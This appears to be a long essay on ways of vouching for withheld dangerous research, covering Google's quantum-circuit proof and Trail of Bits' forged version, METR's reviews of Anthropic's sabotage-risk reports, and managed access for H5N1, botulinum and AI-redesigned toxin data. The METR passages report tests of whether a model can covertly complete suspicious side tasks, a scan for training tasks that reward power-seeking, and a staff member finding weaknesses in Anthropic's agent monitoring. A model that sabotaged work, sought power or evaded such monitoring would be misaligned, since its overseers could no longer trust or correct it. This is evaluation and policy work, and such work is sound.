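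The source of the test inputs matters because a team that chose its own could pick ones that a faulty circuit happened to handle correctly. When the inputs come from the circuit's bytes, any change to the circuit produces a new set of inputs, and the team can't choose them directly. Suppose a circuit gave the wrong answer for 1 per cent of all possible inputs. Its chance of passing every test would be at most

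0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130,

which is less than one in 10^39. A cheat who tried a billion billion slightly different circuits would still almost certainly fail. Passing the tests is therefore very strong evidence that the circuit is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs. That is accurate enough for the attack, because an error rate of 1 per cent in the additions would make it fail at most 1 per cent of the time.

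Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their framing of the claim lets readers infer two features of the design, but both were common in recent papers. They also point out that the proof relies on elliptic curves for its own security, so anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could forge the proof.

Other researchers had shown that zero-knowledge proofs could work for software flaws, but mostly by applying them to flaws that were already public. Google's team used one to announce a new attack, so readers had no published version to check the claim against.

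### How Trail of Bits forged a better result

About two weeks after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. The firm had looked for bugs in the program that examined the circuit, as it would with any other software. It had not advanced quantum computing or broken the mathematics of the proof.

One bug let a circuit use Toffoli gates without adding to the count. Another let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that is impossible on a real quantum computer, which made saving memory much easier. Trail of Bits used both bugs to design a circuit that gave the right answer in all 9,024 tests but could not run on a real quantum computer.

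| | Google, saving gates | Google, saving qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. A total of zero would have made a specialist suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have claimed almost any number, and a real fraudster would have chosen a believable one. The forged proof passed Google's original verification software, and nothing in it would have distinguished it from a proof of a real improvement.

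Forging the proof still took considerable work. The first version needed 1,288 qubits, fewer than one of Google's circuits but more than the other, and Trail of Bits had to combine two published arithmetic methods to cut the excess.

Proving that a program ran correctly takes a lot of computation, and the amount rises with every step the program runs. Trail of Bits presumes that Google left out some routine safety checks to keep the number of steps down. One of the bugs came from leaving out those checks.

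In a version of their paper dated 15 April, Babbush and colleagues at Google noted that they had fixed a bug in the program that allowed false proofs, and they issued new proofs with the same limits. The published hashes also changed, because the team had started to hash the circuit files directly instead of a processed version of them. The team states that the circuits are identical, but readers can't check this unless Google publishes them.

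The forgery showed that the software would have accepted a false claim, though it did not show that Google's claim was false. Until the fix, readers had to rely mainly on the team's reputation. The corrected proofs restored much of the evidence, and Schrottenloher's published design later reached similar totals independently of the proof software.

Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs change what readers have to trust but don't eliminate the need for trust. Readers of Google's paper no longer had to trust a few experts on quantum circuits, but they had to trust the checking program, the software that turned it into a proof, and the people who had reviewed both. Trail of Bits says it could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for using it. An author who hides the method should therefore publish as much of the checking software as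 possible.

A proof also doesn't help people who need the details. Trail of Bits notes that a proof can persuade users to install a patch, but that defenders also learn from the technical account that normally follows. Other researchers can't build on a circuit they have never seen.

### Trusted reviewers

Many claims about danger are arguments that no program can check. For example, Anthropic argues in its reports on sabotage risk that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting harmfully on their own. The argument relies on test results, descriptions of how the company trains its models, and a good deal of judgement. Anthropic removes some passages before publication, but it has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read those passages.

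The arrangement began with a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers compared the full draft of that report with the redacted one. They also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, saw samples of its test data, and interviewed key employees. They asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions they expected to rely on, and published the questions but not the answers.

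Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts were fairly small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. METR agreed that they either guarded against misuse or protected commercially sensitive information, and found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which assured readers that the company had not quietly altered the rest of the text.

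METR found that some of the hidden evidence mattered. Part of the argument depended on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic had removed the figures that supported this. METR agreed that the figures should stay hidden but asked the company to summarise them. The published report described what kind of evidence METR had seen. Readers couldn't check the figures, but they knew that this step of the argument relied on them and that an outsider had examined them.

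METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, discusses five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. Redacting the four intellectual property passages was ordinary commercial secrecy, so at most one of the five is an example of partial disclosure.

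The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and criticised several of the arguments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, so some of its confidence came from public evidence.

METR also published facts that it had learned only by asking. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded power-seeking, and the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. A basic check by hand suggested that these tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also told METR about problems with a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried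 that other experiments contained undetected errors.

A reviewer who checks only the redactions can miss what the author never wrote down, because that kind of omission leaves no visible gap. METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each thing that Anthropic had mentioned only in private correspondence. A reviewer should therefore ask what is missing from the full version as well as what the author cut from it.

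Reviewers are more credible when they sometimes disagree in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found that part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's list of publications, a staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An attack like this can uncover problems that the company does not know about, which reading its report is unlikely to do.

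Reviewers still depend on the company for access, and the terms of that access can limit what they tell the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that AI companies could leave without any announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Under such terms, readers can't tell whether a company left because the review was going badly.

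Sharing the withheld part with a reviewer also means it could be stolen from the reviewer. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and had later probed its public systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

### Choosing between the three

| | Hash commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
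| Cost | Seconds of computing | Specialist programming and heavy computing | Weeks of expert time, and access to secret material |
| What readers have to trust | The hash function, and a dated public copy of the hash | The checking program and the proof software | The reviewer's skill and independence, and the author's honesty with the reviewer |
| What readers learn | Whether the author has changed the text | Whether something hidden passes stated tests | What an informed outsider thinks of the claim and the cuts |
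| Best suited to | Findings that the author will publish later | Claims that a program can check | Arguments and evidence that need judgement |

Publishing a hash takes so little effort that an author who expects to publish the method eventually has little reason not to do it. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the effort only if a program can measure the important part of the claim, as it could for Google's circuits. Most other findings need a reviewer to check them.

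Authors can also combine these methods. Google's proof included a hash of the circuit, and Anthropic has outside firms check many of the flaws in its ledger. An author who relies on a reviewer could publish a hash of the exact text the reviewer read. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. If Anthropic had published a hash of each full version and later released the hidden passages, readers could confirm that METR had reviewed those same passages.

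Biological claims can rarely be proved by computation alone. One exception might be a claim that a DNA screening program fails to flag a certain sequence. If the program were public, an author could in principle prove that they had such a sequence without revealing it. But the proof would not show that the sequence could harm anyone, which normally takes an experiment. A proof can show that a computer processed a set of laboratory measurements correctly, but not that the measurements were accurate or that anyone made them. A hash of the laboratory's notes has the same limitation.

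A biologist who withholds a method will usually need a reviewer to check the claim, and reading the full manuscript may not be enough. Only tests on the strain itself corrected the claim about botulinum antitoxins, and a reviewer who only read the full manuscript in 2013 might well have believed it. A second laboratory could have provided a stronger check by repeating the antitoxin test before publication and announcing only whether it got the same result. That would have taken longer and put a dangerous organism in another building, which adds some accident risk.

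Even that check is impossible for mirror bacteria, because nobody has made any. The specialists Relman asked to look for flaws could only examine the reasoning.

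## Giving the withheld part to people who need it

A trusted reviewer reads the withheld part to vouch for it, but other people need it for their own work. A company that screens DNA orders may need dangerous sequences to test a fix to its screening system. A vaccine developer may need details of the microbe, and a scientist who doubts the finding needs the method to repeat it. Managed access means giving the withheld part only to vetted applicants, on stated terms.

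Some researchers send the withheld part to a few people they trust. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the genome scientist Harold Garner and his team thought of a way to label laboratory strains so that investigators could trace an attack to its source. Garner worried that publishing the idea would help someone evade the tracing, so the team described it in a short paper for some government agencies and did not circulate it widely. It is unclear whether any agency used the idea, and a scientist who might have improved it could not have known to ask. Under managed access, the public knows that the withheld part exists and how to apply for it.

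### What a scheme needs

Whoever sets up the scheme first sorts the withheld part into tiers by how much each piece would help someone do harm. Applicants for a table of results can then face fewer checks than applicants for working software. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Butchello, 2026) proposes such tiers for AI models used in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one route for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology, and directs those that need its most capable biological models to a separate route.

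Whoever runs the scheme then has to establish who the applicants are and what they want to do. Medical archives already do this to protect patients' privacy. ImmPort, a US archive of immunology data, accepts only certain login accounts for its restricted studies and rejects personal email addresses. Applicants give their institution and intended use, sign an agreement, and wait for a committee to review the request.

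A committee that handles dangerous information has to decide whether the applicant is honest, whether the project makes sense, and whether the project needs the withheld part. An applicant with a good project may need only a lower tier of access. The use agreement should cover how recipients store the material, whether they can share it with colleagues, what they may publish about it, and when they must delete it.

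These agreements are harder to enforce than the terms for using an AI model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but a recipient who has downloaded a file can keep a copy whatever the agreement says. The checks before release therefore matter more.

The scheme also needs an end date, or at least a date on which someone must decide whether to continue it. Because researchers change jobs and grants run out, it needs a body that will outlast the project to answer applications. If nobody is left to answer them, the withheld part will stay secret permanently, even though nobody decided that it should.

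### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

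That December, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to give those details to researchers who needed them to protect public health. The advice was not binding, and *Science* made its response depend heavily on whether the government could produce a clear plan for sharing the withheld details with responsible scientists.

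The board mainly argued that even a small chance of somebody copying the work was too high, because a flu virus that spread easily and killed a large share of its victims could cause a catastrophic pandemic. Most readers could learn that the danger was real without learning how to create it.

Fouchier, Kawaoka and their supporters replied that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed the details to recognise a dangerous virus in nature. They also hoped the results would convince governments that H5N1 could cause a pandemic and persuade them to stockpile vaccines. Some of the information had already spread, because reviewers had read the manuscripts and Fouchier had presented his results at a conference.

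The government had little legal basis for sharing results with selected people without publishing or classifying them. The 1985 directive barred it from restricting unclassified results of federally funded research unless a statute allowed it. The authors could agree to withhold details, but the government would still have needed a lawful way to distribute them.

American export controls made it harder to give the withheld part to people who needed it. The controls generally exempt published information and fundamental research that scientists are free to share. But scientists who voluntarily accept limits on communicating their results may lose that exemption, according to the National Academies. A journal could therefore publish a method without a licence, while a scientist might need one to email the same method to a vetted laboratory abroad. Showing controlled information to a foreign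 colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. Exchanges between US citizens at home do not, so the controls would have obstructed many legitimate recipients without stopping a malicious American from getting the information.

A government agency that held the details would also have been subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request its records. To refuse a request, the agency would have needed to show that an exemption applied. The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He objected, but applied and received one.

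The practical problems were just as serious. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, later listed some of them for the National Academies. Somebody would have to hold the data, set the criteria for access and decide who met them. He also asked how information could stay confidential once it reached a university or public health laboratory. The international flu monitoring network included well over a hundred national centres, many in countries where the virus was circulating. Fouchier's team had started from a virus collected in Indonesia, and in 2011 governments had just agreed on new terms for sharing flu samples and the benefits of research on them. It would have been awkward to ask those countries for viruses while an American committee decided whether their scientists could read the results.

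In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up a channel for giving the withheld details to people who needed them quickly enough, and favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. The US board reconsidered at the end of March, about three months after its first recommendation became public. By then it had revised manuscripts and new information, including Fouchier's clarification that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

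The board reversed its recommendation partly because there was no channel for sharing the details and partly because it had changed its view of the risks and benefits. It had recommended sending the details to vetted researchers before anyone had worked out who would send them, to whom, or under what law, and the surveillance laboratories had to wait for them in the meantime. Later in 2012 the editors of *Nature* decided as a general policy not to remove key findings or distribute them only to selected recipients.

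### The botulinum toxin

The Californian researchers who withheld the sequence of a new botulinum toxin in 2013 had an easier task than the flu researchers. They had proposed the omission themselves after consulting several US government agencies, and the journal agreed to leave the sequence out until new treatments were available. Far fewer laboratories needed the sequence than would have needed the flu data.

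That condition for release was in a sense already met on the day the papers appeared, because an existing antitoxin worked. But the people who had set the condition believed that no treatment existed, and outsiders could not properly test that belief without the withheld material. A fixed review date would have been safer than waiting for a new treatment.

The correction took about 20 months. The first reports appeared in October 2013. Government scientists published the strain's genome in December 2014, and in June 2015 a team led by Susan Maslanka at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that a standard antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

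Lewis and colleagues' view that secrecy slowed the correction is plausible. The toxin turned out to be similar enough to known types that specialists with the sequence might have suspected sooner that an existing antitoxin would work. But nobody knows how much time publication would have saved, because confirming the suspicion required the toxin itself, which few laboratories could handle safely.

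This is a common difficulty in biology, where a managed access scheme may have to supply a sample as well as a file. The United States already requires laboratories that keep these bacteria to register with the government and pass security checks. The Californian researchers could have offered both the strain and the sequence to every registered laboratory able to test antitoxins. This would have widened access without a new system of checks, though it would have added some risk of accidents.

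### Microsoft's protein study

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a known toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. Screening mostly compares orders with known dangerous sequences, so it could miss a redesigned protein with a very different sequence. If that protein kept roughly the same shape, it might still work.

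Wittmann produced thousands of redesigned versions of one well-known toxin, and the screening software at two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, failed to detect them. He and a larger team then extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). They generated more than 76,000 variants on computers and ran them through four screening tools.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that before the fix, tools differed greatly in how well they flagged the variants most likely to work. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that in some cases a tool flagged barely any of them. The paper reported that after the updates, the tools flagged about 97 per cent of these variants on average.

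The team used predicted structures to judge which variants were likely to work, and did not make the proteins. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, called this an important limitation because many of the worrying designs might be too difficult to produce. A later laboratory study tested the same approach with harmless proteins and suggested that current AI tools may not be good enough to design proteins that both keep working and escape the updated screening.

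### Who learned of the flaw, and when

The team used coordinated vulnerability disclosure, much as Anthropic does when it reports software flaws to maintainers before describing them in public.

| Date | Recipients | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA companies | Redesigned versions of one toxin, to test their screening |
| Late 2023 | A few trusted contacts, including White House biosecurity officials | The first technical report |
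| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | A confidential team that included makers of screening software | Test sequences and results, to develop and check the fixes |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA companies' biosecurity association | The weakness, details of the fix, and where to get updated software |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with many details withheld |
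| October 2025 | The public | The journal article, with more data and a way to apply for the rest |

The team had to decide whom to tell while the screening was still vulnerable. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a rule of thumb from Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies. Anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told about it. Beal saw "no reason to offer an open door to people on the outside". The rule is partly sensible, because telling such people adds little to what they could work out themselves. But skill does not show that someone is trustworthy, and some of the people who most need a fix may be unable to repeat the experiment.

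Fixing the first weakness took much less time than deciding how to publish it. Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, and that the team had expanded the work within about two months. The team then spent from a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to put in the paper. Governments and biosecurity specialists gave it contradictory advice. Some thought such details should never circulate, while others thought nobody could build defences without them.

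When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld, and managed access was the compromise. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* claims that, to the company's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before.

### The tiers at IBBIS

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now holds the withheld part. NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent organisation based in Geneva (NTI, 2024).

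The team chose the tiers by asking what each kind of data would add to what an attacker could already do with public tools. This is close to asking about reconstruction uplift, although the team relied on discussion, not an experiment with matched groups. It decided that some data left out of the preprint added little risk, and included that data in the journal article. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and the technical lead at IBBIS, said that biologists who had read the preprint found its concrete data more convincing than earlier warnings about AI.

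The team sorted the rest into three tiers. The redesigned sequences alone would save an attacker some work. The sequences with the screening results would save more, because the results show which designs escaped detection. The complete software would help most, since an attacker would not have to assemble the tools.

Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that requires confidentiality. Alexanian said the checks were modelled on DNA companies' customer screening, and that the question was "not of what gets you in but what gets you out". In other words, most people with a recognisable institution and a reasonable purpose should succeed. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons and let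 them reply.

Microsoft has also given IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules let IBBIS release data when the risk subsides, and provide for a successor if IBBIS closes. This is the most complete answer so far to Campbell's questions, but the rules set no release date, so the data could stay restricted unless someone checks whether the risk has subsided.

The scheme already covers a second set of data. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the updated software still caught the redesigned proteins when a customer disguised the order in an additional way. Two of the four tools caught them robustly without further changes, and the other two improved when upgraded. The team withheld the supplementary data and directed readers to IBBIS.

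That study shows that the scheme can take on new material, but it provides little evidence of how well outsiders fare, because nearly all its authors had worked on the first paper. Neither Microsoft's accounts nor the 2026 study gives the number of requests IBBIS has received or granted, and no figure turned up elsewhere. Without one, readers cannot tell whether IBBIS approves most applicants, as Alexanian hoped, or whether few people apply. IBBIS could publish the number of applications and refusals for each tier, and the typical waiting time, without identifying anyone.

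### Why this channel was possible

Microsoft's team had several advantages over the officials who tried to arrange a way to share the withheld details of the bird flu papers. One was that screening companies already had the fix, so the team could spend more than a year on the terms of access without leaving those companies exposed. In 2012, the laboratories that needed the flu details had to wait while officials argued.

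The withheld part was also useful to fewer people. A DNA company could install updated software without seeing the sequences used to test it, and only people developing or studying screening needed the restricted tiers. Flu laboratories, by contrast, would have needed the biological details to know what to look for.

The custodian was a private organisation, so it did not have the same duty as a US agency to answer public records requests. The authors also wanted to withhold the data, whereas the flu researchers had objected to doing so. Export rules could still be a problem for a Geneva body with applicants around the world, and Microsoft did not explain in its announcement how the scheme would handle those rules.

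The botulinum researchers had some of the same advantages, including a willingness to share and a small group of likely users. They had no public application process like the one at IBBIS, but they might have been able to build a modest one from the existing register of laboratories.

### Leaks

Every recipient is another person who could lose the withheld part, have it stolen, or pass it on. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, and the chances are independent. With n recipients over t years, the chance of at least one leak is

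1 − 0.99^(n × t).

Over five years, that is about 22 per cent with 5 recipients and 92 per cent with 50. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the chances would not be fully independent if recipients used the same vulnerable software. But the calculation shows why Campbell's doubt about confidentiality was reasonable for a channel serving more than a hundred flu laboratories. The doubt applies less to a scheme with few users, or to one whose secret matters for only a few months.

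A custodian can sometimes help applicants without sending them the withheld data. If a company wants to know whether its new screening software catches the redesigned proteins, it could send the software to the custodian, which would run the test and return the score. The company would not learn which sequences the software missed, so it might need a higher tier of access to fix any failures, but many applicants would not need that.

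Custodians can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that they can trace a leaked file to its source. This may deter carelessness, but it cannot retrieve a leaked file and would do little to deter someone who expected to escape punishment.

### Favouritism

A committee that cannot read applicants' intentions will tend to rely on their credentials. FAS's *Dual Use Research* objected on these grounds to the proposed channel for sharing withheld bird flu research, asking who would decide which scientists were responsible, and by what measure. A professor with a clean criminal record at a famous university is not necessarily more trustworthy than an unknown scientist with a minor conviction. The epidemiologist D. A. Henderson worried that scientists might be refused grants or jobs because they lacked access.

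The anthrax letters support the first part of this objection. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and some people still dispute the conclusion. Someone with his record would have passed almost any check based on employment and expertise.

Credentials are still useful, because an institution can confirm that an applicant exists, supervise the work and suffer consequences if something goes wrong. But these advantages are unevenly distributed. A scientist at a poorly funded laboratory may have no secure computer system and no legal department to approve the agreement, even if the laboratory is in a country where a new disease is likely to appear. People who already know the authors can also get access more easily. Early in Microsoft's project, for example, Horvitz could approach the heads of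 DNA companies and officials at the White House directly.

IBBIS sensibly accepts explanations from applicants without an institution and gives reasons when it refuses a request. A custodian could go further by paying for secure access when an applicant cannot afford it. It should also keep authors from judging requests made by their own critics or competitors. This could be a concern at IBBIS because its technical lead co-wrote the papers, although a separate expert committee reviews the requests.

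### Replication

Campbell objected to selective distribution partly on scientific grounds. He told the National Academies that removing key data or methods prevents proper peer review and later research, and that a field becomes less reliable if nobody tries to repeat its results. He also thought that uncertainty about publishing and getting credit might discourage young scientists from entering the field.

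Managed access solves only part of this problem. A vetted scientist can repeat the work, but if they get a different result, the confidentiality agreement may prevent them from publishing the details that explain why. Other readers would then have two conflicting claims and no way to choose between them. The agreement should therefore let recipients publish that a replication failed, along with summary figures, and share the full explanation with other approved recipients.

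Some of the most useful replications require the most dangerous tier of withheld material. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and co-wrote the protein study, wants someone to repeat it about every six months because the AI tools it used are already two years out of date. Anyone repeating it would gain little from the old sequences and would want the software, which IBBIS guards most closely, or would have to build their own version from public tools.

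Harmless substitutes can reduce this problem. The laboratory study that followed Microsoft's work used safe proteins in place of toxins to test whether redesigned proteins still worked. Other scientists can repeat such experiments without applying for anything dangerous. However, they have to assume that the safe proteins behave like the toxins, and checking that directly would require using the toxins.

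## Weighing the release: whom withholding delays, and at what cost

An author who has set up managed access still has to show that withholding does more good than harm. Whether it does depends on who would have learned the withheld details anyway, what they would have done with them, and what everyone else loses by not seeing them.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a paper helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They ask who would learn the finding without the paper, who could use the finding, and whether a defence exists and can spread.

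Publication helps attackers most when they have the skill to use a finding but not to make it. It adds little for those who would make the discovery themselves or get it from other attackers, or for those who could not apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between these groups the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what an author releases. A scientific insight is most useful to capable people who had not quite reached it, while finished code is most useful to people with less skill. An author may therefore have good reason to withhold code after publishing the idea behind it.

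Defenders gain from a paper only if it contains something they lacked and can use for protection. In the 1960s, a published design for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped anyone build a better shelter. Shelter planners needed to know how large the explosions were and that fallout was dangerous, and they could learn both without the design.

Authors who want to publish often argue that attackers already have the knowledge, as Liu and colleagues did about companies that sell manipulation of AI search. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A government may already know a method that many less skilled people have not worked out.

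They also reject the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, because a field in which everyone expects others to publish will withhold nothing. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but an author estimating how much one omission will achieve has to take the rival paper into account, since the omitted detail will stay secret only until that paper appears.

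Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security. It leaves out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, and they say their analysis should be only one input to a decision. They suggest it could extend to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. For accidents, the best defence may be to fix the technology before publishing it.

### Why software norms may not suit AI

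Shevlane and Dafoe argue against applying software norms to AI mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice.

Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial remedy. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect such articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, so the detector could help attackers too. A system that caught imitated voices might also have to monitor ordinary telephone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

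They were writing in 2020, mainly about AI that imitates people. Defenders can at least patch the flaws that AI finds in software, but recent evidence makes the case for openness look weaker there too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents paired tasks of attacking and repairing the same flaws. Whether the agents did better at attack or repair depended on the system and the software. In five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions, they scored higher at repair in two and at attack in three. On 209 publicly known flaws, one system managed 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while another managed 161 attacks and 175 repairs.

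Many of the repairs were also incomplete. In 92 of 524 test periods, another exploit still worked after a defender had stopped the original one. Some of these periods covered unfinished repairs, and the tests were not independent, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

A patch protects users only once they install it. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting rose from 32 days to 43, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) adds that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of critical flaws in 2025, down 12 percentage points in a year.

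Attackers have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the latest estimate at minus 7 days, meaning attacks began a week before the patch on average. The average includes only exploited flaws, and many flaws are never exploited.

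If attackers are already using a flaw, withholding the details cannot delay them, and users need a warning at once. But if users take six weeks to install a patch, publishing the details sooner gives other attackers time to use them. Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix to publish details, which may be enough for software that updates itself but is shorter than the median patching time Verizon found.

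### Whom secrecy delays

Withholding is useful only if it delays the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of how developers release AI systems, which applies to research findings only by analogy. People who are refused an AI system may steal it, copy its behaviour or use a similar one from another country. People who are refused part of a finding might steal it, reconstruct it or discover it independently. The analogy is imperfect because a finding can leak piece by piece, whereas Commey treats access as all or nothing.

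Let s be the rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute, and d the rate at which ordinary defenders obtain one, both per year. Commey assumes that a group that has not yet succeeded is as likely to succeed in one week as in any other, so the average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. Commey's illustrative values of s = 0.95 and d = 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

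The chance that adversaries have a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−st). Publication would raise that chance to 100 per cent, so it adds e^(−st). The same formulas apply to defenders, with d in place of s. The table gives the results after one year. Its first two rows use Commey's values, and the last assumes much faster adversaries.

| Rates per year | Adversaries who have it anyway | Defenders who have it anyway | Added by publication: adversaries | Added by publication: defenders |
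|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95, d = 0.70 | 61% | 50% | 39 points | 50 points |
| s = 0.2, d = 1.5 | 18% | 78% | 82 points | 22 points |
| s = 6, d = 0.70 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2 points | 50 points |

Secrecy can easily delay defenders more than adversaries, because the two groups have different means. An intelligence agency can steal files, hire specialists or pay an intermediary. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software can rarely do any of these, and will usually obey the rules that exclude them.

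Something similar happened in July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They finished the work with a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Commey cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the incident does show that a restriction meant for attackers can obstruct the people responding to an attack.

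The faster side can still gain more from publication. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries are four times as fast as defenders (s = 2 and d = 0.5), but the information is five times as useful to them. After a year, publication adds about 0.68 units of useful capability for adversaries (5 × e^(−2)) and 0.61 for defenders.

There are also opportunists, who would use a published method but wouldn't go to the trouble of finding one, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the method. Withholding a detail that a foreign government already has may still be worthwhile if it keeps the detail from thousands of opportunists.

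### The chance of a useful head start

Giving defenders a head start protects people only if they put a defence in place before adversaries obtain the details and before publication. Let m be the rate per year at which defenders put a defence in place, and t the length of the head start in years.

The defenders might finish at any moment u during the window. Their chance of finishing at about that moment is proportional to m × e^(−mu), and the chance that adversaries are still without the details is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

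∫₀ᵗ m × e^(−mu) × e^(−su) du = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if both had unlimited time. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before publication.

Suppose defenders need three months on average, so m = 4, and the window is half a year. With Commey's value for adversaries, s = 0.95, the chance of success is

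4/4.95 × (1 − e^(−2.475)) ≈ 0.74.

Now suppose adversaries need only two months on average, about as long as Schrottenloher took to reconstruct Google's circuits. Then s = 6, and the chance falls to

4/10 × (1 − e^(−5)) ≈ 0.40.

| Window | Success if s = 0.95 | Success if s = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 27% | 23% |
| 3 months | 57% | 37% |
| 6 months | 74% | 40% |
| 1 year | 80% | 40% |
| No end date | 81% | 40% |

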